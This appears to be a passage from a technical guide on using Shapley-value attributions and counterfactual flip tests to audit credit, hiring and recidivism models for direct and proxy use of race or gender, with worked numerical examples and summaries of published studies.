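These intervals assume that the auditor knows each person's race. They are also based on one background sample, so she should repeat the calculation with fresh background samples. They describe only the model she tested, and a retrained version could have different attributions. Sampling noise in individual attributions raises their mean absolute value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an input whose true attribution is zero for everyone will have an estimated mean absolute attribution of about 0.08.

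An auditor who tests 20 inputs separately at the 95% level should expect about one false alarm if no input differs between the groups. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) mentions the Bonferroni correction as one remedy. For 20 inputs, it raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02.

LinkedIn instead uses a bootstrap, redrawing the sample with replacement, typically 1,000 times, and taking the interval from the spread of the results. It reports a disparity only if the groups' intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference at the 5% level. If both averages have the same standard error, they must differ by 3.92 standard errors for their 95% intervals to separate, but a difference of 2.77 is already significant. The bootstrap doesn't account for errors in BISG, because it keeps each person's inferred probabilities fixed.

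Questions about the population, rather than a particular model, require more complicated methods. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) estimate how strongly inputs affect the true expected outcome. A trained model only approximates that outcome, and its errors bias a simple average of attributions, so they correct for this bias. Auditors of a finished model don't need the correction because they are studying the model itself.

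### Keeping the audit independent

A party that controls the model or the sample can make a sensitive attribute look unimportant. The auditor should therefore get the full list of decisions for a given period and randomly select the cases to explain and the background sample from it herself. She should also record a digital fingerprint of the model file, or have a third party hold a copy, so that she can detect any change to the model during the audit. If she can only query the model, she can rerun past applications and check that the outputs match those on record.

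Separating the data can protect privacy without making the auditor independent. At LinkedIn, one team holds the demographic data and another holds the model's scores. They exchange encrypted records and only group totals are decrypted, but both teams work for LinkedIn. Osoba and colleagues contrast this with Project Lighthouse, Airbnb's system for measuring racial differences in booking acceptance, which involves an outside organisation.

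Finally, the auditor can compare the attributions with a gap between the groups that she has measured separately. On any one scale, the differences between the groups' average attributions add up to the difference between their average outputs. In the approval example, the average probability is 60% for men and 20% for women, so the differences in probability attributions sum to 40 percentage points. If the lender's records show that it approved about 60% of men and 20% of women, the totals agree. If they show 70% and 20%, she has to find out why. The model or sample may be wrong, or staff may have overruled the model. The differences in log-odds attributions sum to 2.20 here and can't be compared with approval rates. Agreement does not prove that the split among the inputs is right, since different value functions can divide the same 40 points differently.

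## Choosing how missing inputs are filled in

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe a trained model as undefined when some of its inputs are missing. The rule an auditor uses to fill in those inputs can determine the audit's result. Sarpong and Commey say that this choice is often the one that matters most in Shapley-based attribution.

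### The interventional and conditional rules

Suppose the auditor knows only an applicant's postcode. Under the interventional rule, she replaces the postcode in every record of the background sample with the applicant's, runs the model on each record and averages the outputs. Under the conditional rule, she leaves the records unchanged and averages the model's outputs over people in postcodes similar to the applicant's.

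In general, let xₛ be the applicant's values for the known inputs S. Let Xₛ and Xᵣ be a randomly chosen person's values for the known inputs and for the remaining ones. The two value functions are

interventional: v(S) = E( f(xₛ, Xᵣ) )

conditional: v(S) = E( f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ )

They differ only in the condition after the bar. This condition has no effect if the inputs are independent, because knowing Xₛ then gives no information about Xᵣ.

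The interventional rule takes all the missing inputs from a single person's record, so it preserves their relationships to each other but not to the known inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that draws each missing input separately, which produces even more impossible combinations. The analysts in its study still rated this variant the clearest, so an explanation can be clear even when it relies on very unrealistic inputs.

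### The loan example under both rules

Model A charges base − x₁ − z and Model B charges base − x₁ − 0.6x₂. Here x₁ is salary, z is race (+1 for white applicants, −1 for non-white) and x₂ is the postcode score, which has a correlation of 0.6 with race. Salary is independent of the other two inputs and its Shapley value is −x₁ under either rule, so the tables below omit it, along with the base rate.

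Model B never sees race, but the auditor can still treat race as a player. Knowing an applicant's race then matters only if it changes the guess about her postcode. The coalition values are:

| Known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 0 | −0.36z |
| Postcode | −0.6x₂ | −0.6x₂ |
| Both | −0.6x₂ | −0.6x₂ |

The entry −0.36z arises because people of race z have an average postcode score of 0.6z, which the model multiplies by −0.6. Under the conditional rule, race therefore adds −0.36z if it comes before postcode and nothing if it comes after. Its attribution is the average of the two, −0.18z, and postcode gets the rest, −0.6x₂ + 0.18z. Under the interventional rule, race gets 0 and postcode gets −0.6x₂.

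In Model A the rules disagree about postcode, which the model ignores. For a white applicant with a postcode score of 1, the values are:

| Known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Race | −1 | −1 |
| Postcode | 0 | −0.73 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

A postcode score of 1 is about 6.5 times as likely for a white applicant as for a non-white one, so 86.7% of the people with this score are white. Their average z is 0.867 − 0.133, or 0.73, and their average rate is 0.73 points below the base. Postcode adds −0.73 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its conditional attribution is about −0.37. Race adds −1 if it comes first and −0.27 if it comes second, an average of about −0.63.

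Averaged within each race, the attributions divide the gap between white and non-white applicants as follows:

| | Model A: race | Model A: postcode | Model B: race | Model B: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Conditional | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The conditional attribution of race is nonzero for both models, so an auditor who looked only at that could not tell that Model A uses race directly while Model B uses a proxy. The interventional attribution of race does distinguish the two models.

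The conditional share of race also depends on which other columns the auditor includes. Suppose she adds an exact copy of the postcode score, and Model B ignores the copy. Race now adds something only if it comes before both postcode columns, which happens in a third of the orders instead of half. Its attribution shrinks from −0.18z to −0.12z, although the model and everyone's interest rate stay the same.

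### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between interventional and conditional values depends on what the explanation is for. They describe interventional values as "true to the model", because only inputs that the model uses can receive credit, and conditional values as "true to the data", because inputs that carry the same information share the credit.

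Chen and colleagues tested this on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value. They then set up to ten of the top-ranked inputs to their averages, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking, so they recommend interventional values for telling rejected applicants what to change.

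This result was close to guaranteed because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum. An input's interventional attribution is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the log-odds move when someone sets the input to its average. The test still shows that conditional values can lead an applicant to try changing inputs that have no effect. But it assumes that she can change one input and leave the others as they are, which is doubtful for inputs like income and debt.

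Their example for the conditional rule used measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional value. But when they switched to an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs, interventional values spread the credit too, so the type of model can matter as much as the rule.

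An audit examines a particular model, which favours the interventional rule. However, Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values in audits to detect reliance on a sensitive attribute that the developers left out. They demonstrate this with a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a conditional attribution because it is correlated with the inputs. Race in Model B is the same kind of case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge other ways to find surrogates, such as checking correlations.

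### The case for the interventional rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, go further and consider the conditional rule a mistake. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Race and postcode are connected in complicated ways in the world, but the model's output depends only on the numbers entered, and entering a different postcode does not change the value in the race column. To find the effect of setting one input, the auditor should therefore let the other inputs vary as they ordinarily do, which gives the interventional formula. She doesn't need to know what causes what outside the model.

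The simplest example from Janzing and colleagues is a model with two yes-or-no inputs that always agree, of which the model uses only one. Suppose the inputs are gender and title (Mr or Ms), half of the applicants are men, and the model uses gender to approve all men and reject all women. The output for a man is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 1/2. The interventional rule gives all of it to gender. The conditional rule gives 1/4 to gender and 1/4 to title, because the title alone is enough to predict the output. Janzing and colleagues object that the conditional rule can give credit to an input even when changing that input would never change the output.

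The same example can also be used to argue against interventional values. If the model is replaced with one that reads the title and ignores gender, every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the interventional attribution of gender drops from 1/2 to 0. The conditional attributions stay at 1/4 each. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in interventional values and show that it occurs in practice. They trained a neural network on census data to predict income, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made nearly the same predictions, but its interventional attribution for sex was zero. Retraining a model with a new random seed can also change which of two collinear inputs an audit identifies, according to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026).

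If a model does not use gender directly, a Shapley value of zero for gender is correct as a measure of direct use, but it does not show an auditor whether the model treats men and women alike.

### People who could not exist

The main objection to the interventional rule is that it can create absurd records. Combining one person's postcode with another person's income may be harmless, but in census data the rule can also produce a husband who has never married. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of someone under 16 with a driver's licence. The training data contained no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be almost anything, and the average includes all of these outputs.

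Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) also argue for the conditional rule in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They want v(S) to be close to the prediction for this applicant when only the inputs in S are known, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations when inputs are strongly correlated, even if the model is linear.

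Whether a value is wrong depends on how the true value is defined, though, and each group's method did well by its own definition. Aas and colleagues treated conditional values as the true ones and measured how far other methods' results were from them. Janzing and colleagues ran experiments with linear models and took the true value to be each input's weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional value.

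An experiment by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues comes closer to a neutral test. They generated records with 20 measurements each. In a normal record, all 20 were close to 0 or all 20 were close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five were close to 0 and the other fifteen close to 1, or the reverse. They trained a model that identified the outliers perfectly, then checked whether the first five measurements received the five largest attributions. Interventional values failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when the measurements had little noise, and for about two-thirds when they had the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often, because interventional values mix measurements from different records, and mixing a normal record near 0 with one near 1 creates an outlier.

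This is good evidence that interventional values can hide why a real record stands out. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they describe the model, because the model does classify the mixed records as outliers.

Rozenfeld, who works at the bank Capital One, replies that extrapolating to impossible people is a practical problem that auditors can at least partly fix, whereas the conditional rule is wrong in principle. With two inputs, the conditional value averages the results of two opposite causal assumptions. In Model B, race gets −0.36z when it is placed first, as if race determined postcode, and 0 when postcode is placed first, as if postcode determined race. Race's attribution is the average, −0.18z, even though moving house does not change a person's race.

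This criticism depends on the assumption that an attribution should describe causes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* argues instead that the two rules measure different quantities. For finding out which inputs carry information about the prediction, a conditional value is suitable and requires no claim about causes, while the impossible people are a real drawback of the other rule. On this reading, −0.18z means that race helps to predict Model B's interest rates. That is true and relevant to an audit, but it does not show how the model arrives at those rates.

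*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but restricts it to plausible inputs. One reason the paper gives is that a developer could otherwise hide a model's bias by changing its predictions for implausible records, which affect the attributions but no real applicant.

### Computing conditional values in practice

The conditional values for the loan example were easy to compute because the formula for the postcode score was known. With real data, the auditor has to estimate how the missing inputs are distributed for every set of known values, and few records, if any, will match an applicant on several inputs at once. Auditors often assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution. They can also give more weight to similar records, or train a neural network to generate plausible values.

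These estimates introduce errors of their own. Rozenfeld gives a formula for linear models with two inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. If the model is bu + cw, the conditional attribution of u is

bu + (r/2)(cu − bw)

For race in Model B (b = 0, c = −0.6, r = 0.6), this gives −0.18z, as before. But the formula requires each input's expected value to change linearly with the other input, as it does when the inputs are normally distributed. Race has only two values here, so the expected value of z does not rise linearly with the postcode score. For the applicant in Model A, the formula gives −0.30 for postcode and −0.70 for race, but the correct values are −0.37 and −0.63. Software that treats race as normally distributed makes the same error.

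Auditors should also check which rule their software uses. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional rule by default. An alternative version is meant to account for correlations by estimating missing inputs from the paths that training records took through the trees. But Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues found, in data on drug use, that its results were closer to interventional values than to conditional ones, so an auditor who wants conditional values should not rely on it.

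### Using causal knowledge

Conditional values treat all correlations the same, whatever their cause. Two other methods let the auditor use what she knows about causes, usually in the form of a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, calculate the model's average output as if someone had set the known inputs in the real world and let the consequences follow. If race influences where people live, setting race changes the distribution of postcodes, but setting the postcode doesn't change race. In Model A, postcode gets nothing, because neither the postcode nor anything it influences enters the calculation. In Model B, race gets −0.18z, the same as its conditional value.

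Heskes and colleagues can also divide an attribution into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through other inputs. The effect of race is entirely direct in Model A and entirely indirect in Model B. An auditor needs this distinction, and the conditional rule could not provide it. Heskes and colleagues argue that interventional values leave out indirect effects that people consider important. For example, they trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington and compared an October day with a December day, both at about 13°C. Interventional values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by the temperature. Causal values also credited the season, since 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

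The drawback is that the answer depends on the causal graph. If race and postcode are correlated only because they share a cause, such as family background, then setting race would not change anyone's postcode, and race gets a value of 0 in Model B. The lender's records would look the same whether race affects postcode or the two share a cause. Grabowicz and colleagues, who devised the loan example, deliberately make no assumption about why race and postcode are related. An auditor who uses causal values has to make such an assumption and defend it with evidence from outside the data. A rough causal order of the inputs is enough in place of a complete graph, provided she also judges whether inputs at the same stage influence each other or share a hidden cause.

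In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020) keep the conditional rule but no longer give every order of the inputs equal weight. If the auditor puts causes before their effects, race comes before postcode and receives −0.36z in Model B. On average, race then accounts for the whole gap of 0.72 points and postcode for none of it. If she puts postcode first, race receives 0.

The second order is meant for what Frye, Rowat and Feige call resolving variables, which are inputs that the sensitive attribute may influence and that may legitimately influence the decision. Placing them first shows whether the sensitive attribute still matters after they have had their full effect. Frye, Rowat and Feige tested this on two sets of artificial university admissions. In both, women applied more often to the more competitive department. This was the only way gender affected admission in the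 first set, where 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that did not appear in the records, and the rates were 64% and 36%. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were not zero in either set. With department placed before gender, the value for gender was zero in the first set and clearly positive in the second, even though the admission rates were almost the same.

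Placing the sensitive attribute first can change the result just as much. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a network to predict income from census data and measured how much each input contributed to the network's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When they put age, sex, race and native country before inputs such as marital status and occupation, sex had the largest value.

For a white applicant with a postcode score of 1, all the methods compare as follows:

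| Method | Model A: race | Model A: postcode | Model B: race | Model B: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Conditional | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Causal, race influences postcode | −1 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Causal, common cause | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Asymmetric, race first | −1 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Asymmetric, postcode first | −0.27 | −0.73 | 0 | −0.60 |

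The last row shows how a careless choice of resolving variable can mislead. It attributes no effect to race in Model B, which is reasonable only if the lender may charge people according to their postcode. In Model A, the discount depends only on race, but the last row attributes most of it to postcode, which the model doesn't use.

Asymmetric values can also change with assumptions that should not affect them. Heskes and colleagues consider a model whose output is 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input gets an attribution of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the attributions change to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even if the first has no influence on the second. Frye, Rowat and Feige themselves advise using only causal information that a subject expert has verified.

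### When both rules give zero

In one special case, an attribution of zero under both the interventional and the conditional rule is enough to show that a model's output is independent of the sensitive attribute. Mougan and colleagues prove that if the model is linear and all inputs, including the sensitive attribute, are independent, the attribute's Shapley values are zero for everyone exactly when the output is independent of the attribute.

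Their counterexample with dependent inputs is the model whose output is x₁ (−2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely), where the sensitive attribute Z is the square of x₁. The model doesn't use Z, so its interventional attribution is zero. For the conditional rule, the coalition values are:

| Known | Conditional value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Z | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ |
| Both | x₁ |

If the auditor knows only that Z is 4, the output could be −2 or 2, which still average 0. Z therefore adds nothing in either order, and its Shapley value is zero for everyone. Yet the output depends on Z, since one group always scores ±1 and the other ±2. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same example to warn that the attribution of a protected attribute cannot prove demographic parity.

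The conditional rule misses the difference because it uses averages, and the groups differ only in how spread out their scores are. It does detect the difference if the lender approves scores above 1.5 and the auditor explains that decision (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) instead of the score. The conditional attribution of Z is then +1/8 for everyone with Z = 4 and −1/8 for everyone with Z = 1, while the interventional attribution remains zero.

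### A rule for each audit question

The four questions of an audit call for different choices:

- Direct use: compute the interventional value of the sensitive attribute. If it is not zero, check that it doesn't come only from implausible records.
- Proxy use: use interventional values for the other inputs, alongside a separate measure of how well each one reveals the sensitive attribute. The conditional value of an attribute that the model never sees can serve as an alarm. If it isn't zero, the attribute helps to predict the output, but a zero does not rule out a proxy.
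- Outcomes: neither rule is needed to measure the gap itself. To find out which inputs the model uses to produce it, divide it with interventional values.
- Process: compare the groups' interventional values. Conditional values would suggest that Model A treats the postcodes of white and non-white applicants differently, when it does not use postcodes at all.

Causal values are worth adding if there is good outside evidence about how the sensitive attribute influences the other inputs, because they separate its direct effects from its indirect ones. Asymmetric values suit an audit that tests whether a difference remains after accounting for a permitted input. The auditor should decide which inputs are permitted before seeing any attributions, because that decision alone can reduce the attribution to race to zero.

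## Testing whether the model uses the sensitive attribute directly

When gender is one of the model's inputs, the auditor starts by computing the interventional attribution of gender for every person in a representative sample. She then looks at the size and direction of these values, how they vary between people, and whether they depend on other inputs.

Suppose a hiring model scores applicants on two inputs, gender and whether they have a degree. Half of the applicants are men, and half of each gender have a degree.

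| | Score, man | Score, woman | Attribution of gender, man | Attribution of gender, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 56 | 50 | +2 | −2 |
| Degree | 58 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The mean absolute attribution is 1 point. The attribution averages +1 for men and −1 for women, so on balance the model favours men. The spread shows that the nonzero attributions all belong to people without a degree. Graduates' attributions are zero, even though changing a graduate's gender would change the score by 2 points.

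These Shapley values are zero because they average effects that cancel. Suppose some of a man's other inputs are replaced with those of a woman from the background sample, and gender in this mixed record is then switched from "woman" to "man". For an attribute with two values, the interventional Shapley value is the resulting change in the model's output, averaged over all orders and all women in the sample and multiplied by the women's share of the sample. For a male graduate, gender comes before the degree in half of the orders. In those orders the degree is a random woman's, and being a man adds 2 points on average. In the other half he keeps his own degree, and being a man subtracts 2 points, so the overall average is zero.

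Effects can also cancel between people. If men scored 4 points higher than women among people without a degree, and 4 points lower among people with one, gender's average attribution would be zero for both men and women. The mean absolute attribution would still be 1, and splitting the values by degree would reveal the pattern.

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, examined attributions of race in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. They could not query the COMPAS software, so they trained a model to imitate its risk categories. The mean absolute attribution of race was 0.05, and the values had two peaks because being white raised the predicted chance of a low-risk score and being African-American lowered it. When they shuffled race among the defendants, the mean absolute attribution was 0.01. An auditor who copies this benchmark has to train a new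 model on the shuffled column, because shuffling the column in a finished linear model leaves the mean absolute attribution unchanged. The result shows that race helped the imitation reproduce the scores, but COMPAS itself may not have used race, since the imitation could have used it in place of information that it lacked.

### Quantitative input influence

Datta and colleagues developed their method, quantitative input influence, for this kind of question. The analyst first chooses a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women whom the system approves. She then replaces one input in every record with a random draw from that input's distribution in the dataset and leaves the other inputs alone, which breaks the correlations between them. The influence of input i is

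ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

where X is the original record and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same record with a random value Uᵢ for input i.

Suppose an employer's software accepts everyone who passes a test and also men who narrowly fail it. Half of the applicants are women. In each gender, 40% pass and 20% narrowly fail, so the software accepts 60% of men and 40% of women. The influence of gender depends on the quantity of interest:

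- For one person, it is the probability that a random gender changes the decision. This is 1/2 for anyone who narrowly failed and 0 for everyone else, an average of 0.1.
- For women as a group, it is the change in their acceptance rate. With random genders the rate would be 50% instead of 40%, so the influence is −10 percentage points.
- For the gap between men and women, it is 20 percentage points, because the gap disappears when gender is random.

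Replacing one input at a time misses joint effects, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Datta and colleagues therefore also replace sets of inputs, taking all the new values from one other record, and measure how much the effect changes when they add an input to each set. The Shapley value averages these changes. For a single person's output, it equals the interventional Shapley value.

They tested the method on the Adult income data and on the survey of young Americans with arrest records. The table compares the correlation between gender and the classifier's output with the average influence of gender on individual decisions. "With" and "without" refer to classifiers trained with and without gender.

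| Classifier | Adult: correlation, with | Adult: correlation, without | Adult: influence, with | Arrests: correlation, with | Arrests: correlation, without | Arrests: influence, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 |
| Support vector machine | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 |
| Decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0.262 | 0.257 | 0.116 |
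| Random forest | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.109 |

Removing gender changed the correlation by at most 0.013, and in two of the eight cases the correlation rose, whereas gender's influence necessarily fell to zero. Correlation therefore barely depends on whether a classifier uses gender. It can also be similar for classifiers that use gender to different degrees. In the Adult dataset, the four correlations are nearly equal, but gender's influence on the support vector machine is almost four times its influence on the random forest.

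Gender affects more decisions than an influence of 0.036 suggests, because Adult contains about twice as many men as women, so more than half of the random draws return the person's own gender. If decisions about men and women are equally sensitive to gender, switching everyone's gender would change about 8% of decisions.

Marital status had the most influence on individual decisions in the income data, while gender and race had relatively little. In the arrest data, drug history had the most influence, followed by gender. The results for gaps between groups were different. Randomising marital status reduced the income classifier's gap between men and women by 9 percentage points, while randomising gender reduced it by 7. In the arrest data, randomising race reduced the racial gap by only about 1 point.

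Datta and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They assigned people random postcodes and made a growing fraction of the postcodes discriminatory by rejecting every member of the protected group who lived there. In the Adult dataset, gender's measured influence rose almost linearly with that fraction, as it should.

Finally, they used Shapley values to explain surprising individual decisions. "Mr X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam, had capital gains of over $14,000, but the classifier put him in the low-income class. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity was the reason. His largest attributions were instead for marital status, relationship and education. "Mr Z", a Black man born in 1984, had no history of drug use or smoking, but the classifier predicted an arrest. His largest attributions were for race, birth year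 and gender.

### When a zero proves that the model ignores the attribute

In a linear model, an input's interventional attribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If the sensitive attribute takes at least two values, some people must differ from the average, so the attribution can be zero for everyone only if the weight is zero. This is the first step in Mougan and colleagues' proof of Lemma 4.1, which covers linear models with independent inputs. For interventional values, they need independence only for the second step, which concerns demographic parity. An auditor can therefore use these values to test a linear model for direct use of the attribute even when the inputs are correlated.

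Jain and colleagues go further and treat a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute as equivalent to demographic parity. The equivalence fails when inputs are correlated. In Model B, for example, race has an attribution of zero, but non-white applicants pay 0.72 points more on average.

A model can also satisfy demographic parity while using race directly. Suppose the lender corrects Model B by adding 0.36 points to white applicants' rates and subtracting 0.36 from non-white applicants' rates. This exactly offsets the average effect of postcode, and what remains of the postcode score is random noise unrelated to race. The rates now have the same distribution for both races, so the model satisfies demographic parity, but race has an attribution of +0.36 or −0.36 for every applicant.

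In a non-linear model, an attribute can have an attribution of zero because its effects on different mixed records cancel out. This cannot happen if the attribute always moves the output in the same direction. For example, if being recorded as a man never lowers a score, an attribution of zero proves that switching the applicant's gender would not change the score, because the average includes the applicant's own record.

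Without such a guarantee, the attribution can be zero for every real person even though the model uses the attribute. Suppose a model scores applicants on gender and title. Half the applicants are men with the title Mr, and the other half are women with the title Ms.

| | Recorded as a man | Recorded as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mr | 60 | 40 |
| Ms | 20 | 40 |

Changing only a man's recorded gender lowers his score from 60 to 40. Yet gender's attribution is zero for him, because being recorded as a man adds 20 points when the title is Mr and subtracts 20 when it is Ms. These effects cancel, and the same happens for women. The title's attribution is +10 for every man and −10 for every woman, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model used only the title.

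*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a similar case with two continuous inputs. It also proves that zero attributions are conclusive if they are checked on every record that can be formed by combining values from the different columns, whether or not such a person exists. The model ignores an input on all of these records if and only if the input's interventional attribution is zero on all of them. In the Mr/Ms example, the attribution of gender is −10 for a woman recorded as Mr and for a man recorded as Ms, so checking these impossible records shows that the model uses gender.

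As a practical remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the attributions. In the example, the mean absolute attribution of gender rises from 0 to 5 when shuffled records are used as both the cases and the background sample. They prove that a small average on shuffled data means the input has little effect on such records, and that this holds for KernelSHAP even when it approximates the true values poorly. But a large average is weaker evidence about real decisions, because it may come from records with combinations of values that no real person could have.

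A large Shapley value for a sensitive attribute in one person's case does not prove that the attribute mattered to that person's outcome. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) calls an input irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that would guarantee that decision. The paper describes a classifier in which an irrelevant input has the largest absolute Shapley value. Such an input may still affect decisions about other people.

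### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit for methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the attributions sum to the person's output minus the average output. Linearity, in their sense, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

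Suppose a credit model adds one point for each year of age, and the average applicant is 40. A 40-year-old then has an attribution of zero for age, although she would score one point more at 41. If the developer adds a bonus for people over 60, scores around age 40 stay the same, but the average contribution of age rises, so the 40-year-old's attribution becomes negative. A penalty instead of a bonus would make it positive. So we can't tell from her attribution how the model responds to small changes in her age.

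The theorem extends this to any person and any continuous input. For any pattern of behaviour near the person's value and any attribution, some model has both. For example, an attribution of zero is possible whether the model's output is flat or steep near that value. An auditor who infers sensitivity from the attribution alone therefore does no better than guessing in the worst case, because her rate of correct alarms is no higher than her rate of false alarms.

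The theorem has two conditions. First, the class of possible models must include models that behave alike near the person and differently elsewhere. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not. Second, the background sample must contain values outside the range the auditor is asking about. If the auditor is asking about ages near 40, a single 60-year-old in the sample is enough.

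The theorem proves that misleading models exist, but not that training usually produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. They tried to infer from SHAP values whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, while simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better. They tested only non-categorical inputs, so the results are evidence about inputs like age or income, but not about a column like sex.

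The theorem probably does not cover recorded sex. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs with "more than a few distinct values", but recorded sex usually has two. The proof changes the model at values far from the person's own, and the only other value of sex is the one the auditor wants to know about. If sex were the model's only input, its attribution would be the other sex's share of the background sample times the difference between the two outputs, so a zero would prove that there was no difference. With more inputs, a zero can still hide direct use, as it did for the graduates, but only if the effects of sex on different records cancel out. The theorem is a more serious problem for an audit of age discrimination, because age has many distinct values.

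Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. They calculate that detecting sensitivity reliably can take about 20,000 queries when the model has ten continuous inputs. Checking whether the model's output for one person depends on an attribute with two values takes only one extra query, in which that attribute is switched and the other inputs stay the same.

### Changing only the attribute

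In the direct check, the auditor copies each record, changes only the sensitive attribute in the copy, runs the model on both versions and notes any change in the score and the decision. For 1,000 applicants this takes 2,000 queries, compared with 4.2 million in the earlier example of estimating Shapley values by sampling.

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, turned this check into a score, the share of inputs for which changing the attribute changes the decision. They wanted to catch discrimination that cancels out in group averages, such as when software favours one race in some cases and the other race in equally many. They tested 20 programs and found that some of the 12 designed to avoid discrimination still discriminated against as much as 98% of a part of the input space. The score can cover all possible inputs, but an auditor who wants to know how many actual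 applicants are affected should use real records.

The auditor should count changes in each direction separately. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, switched the recorded race of 14,801 Black people in US data on reoffending. Two of the four models changed about the same number of predictions, but in very different ways:

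| Model | From "will reoffend" to "will not" | From "will not reoffend" to "will" |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 208 | 184 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0 | 354 |

Joshi's statistical test found a significant imbalance for the second model but not for the first. However, the test only checks whether the changes balance, and all 392 of the random forest's changed predictions depended on race. The second model's direct use of race favoured Black people, since recording them as white made their predictions less favourable. Even so, it predicted "will not reoffend" for only 34% of Black people, compared with 39% of white people. An attribute's direct effect can therefore favour the group that receives less favourable predictions overall.

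Some models give slightly different answers even when nothing important in the input has changed. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested language models on 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and the decision changed in about 5% of pairs. An auditor of such a model should compare the effect of changing a name or race with the effect of trivial edits like these.

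A changed record may also describe an impossible person. In census data, switching only the sex of a husband produces a record of a woman listed as a husband. The auditor can also change "husband" to "wife", but this tests both inputs together. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) instead matches each person with a realistic counterpart in the other group and compares the model's decisions for the pair. The counterpart can differ in many inputs, including proxies for the sensitive attribute, so the comparison does not isolate direct use.

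### Comparing the two methods

The table compares the direct check with Shapley values for the small examples above, and for a model that simply adds 6 points to every man's score:

| Model | Change in score when only gender changes | Mean absolute attribution of gender | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 6 points for every man | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Favours men without a degree and women with one | 6 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
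| Same, with equal and opposite effects | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gender and title | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The direct check is better for showing that a model uses gender and for identifying the people affected. The auditor can reproduce each changed decision, and averaging cannot hide it.

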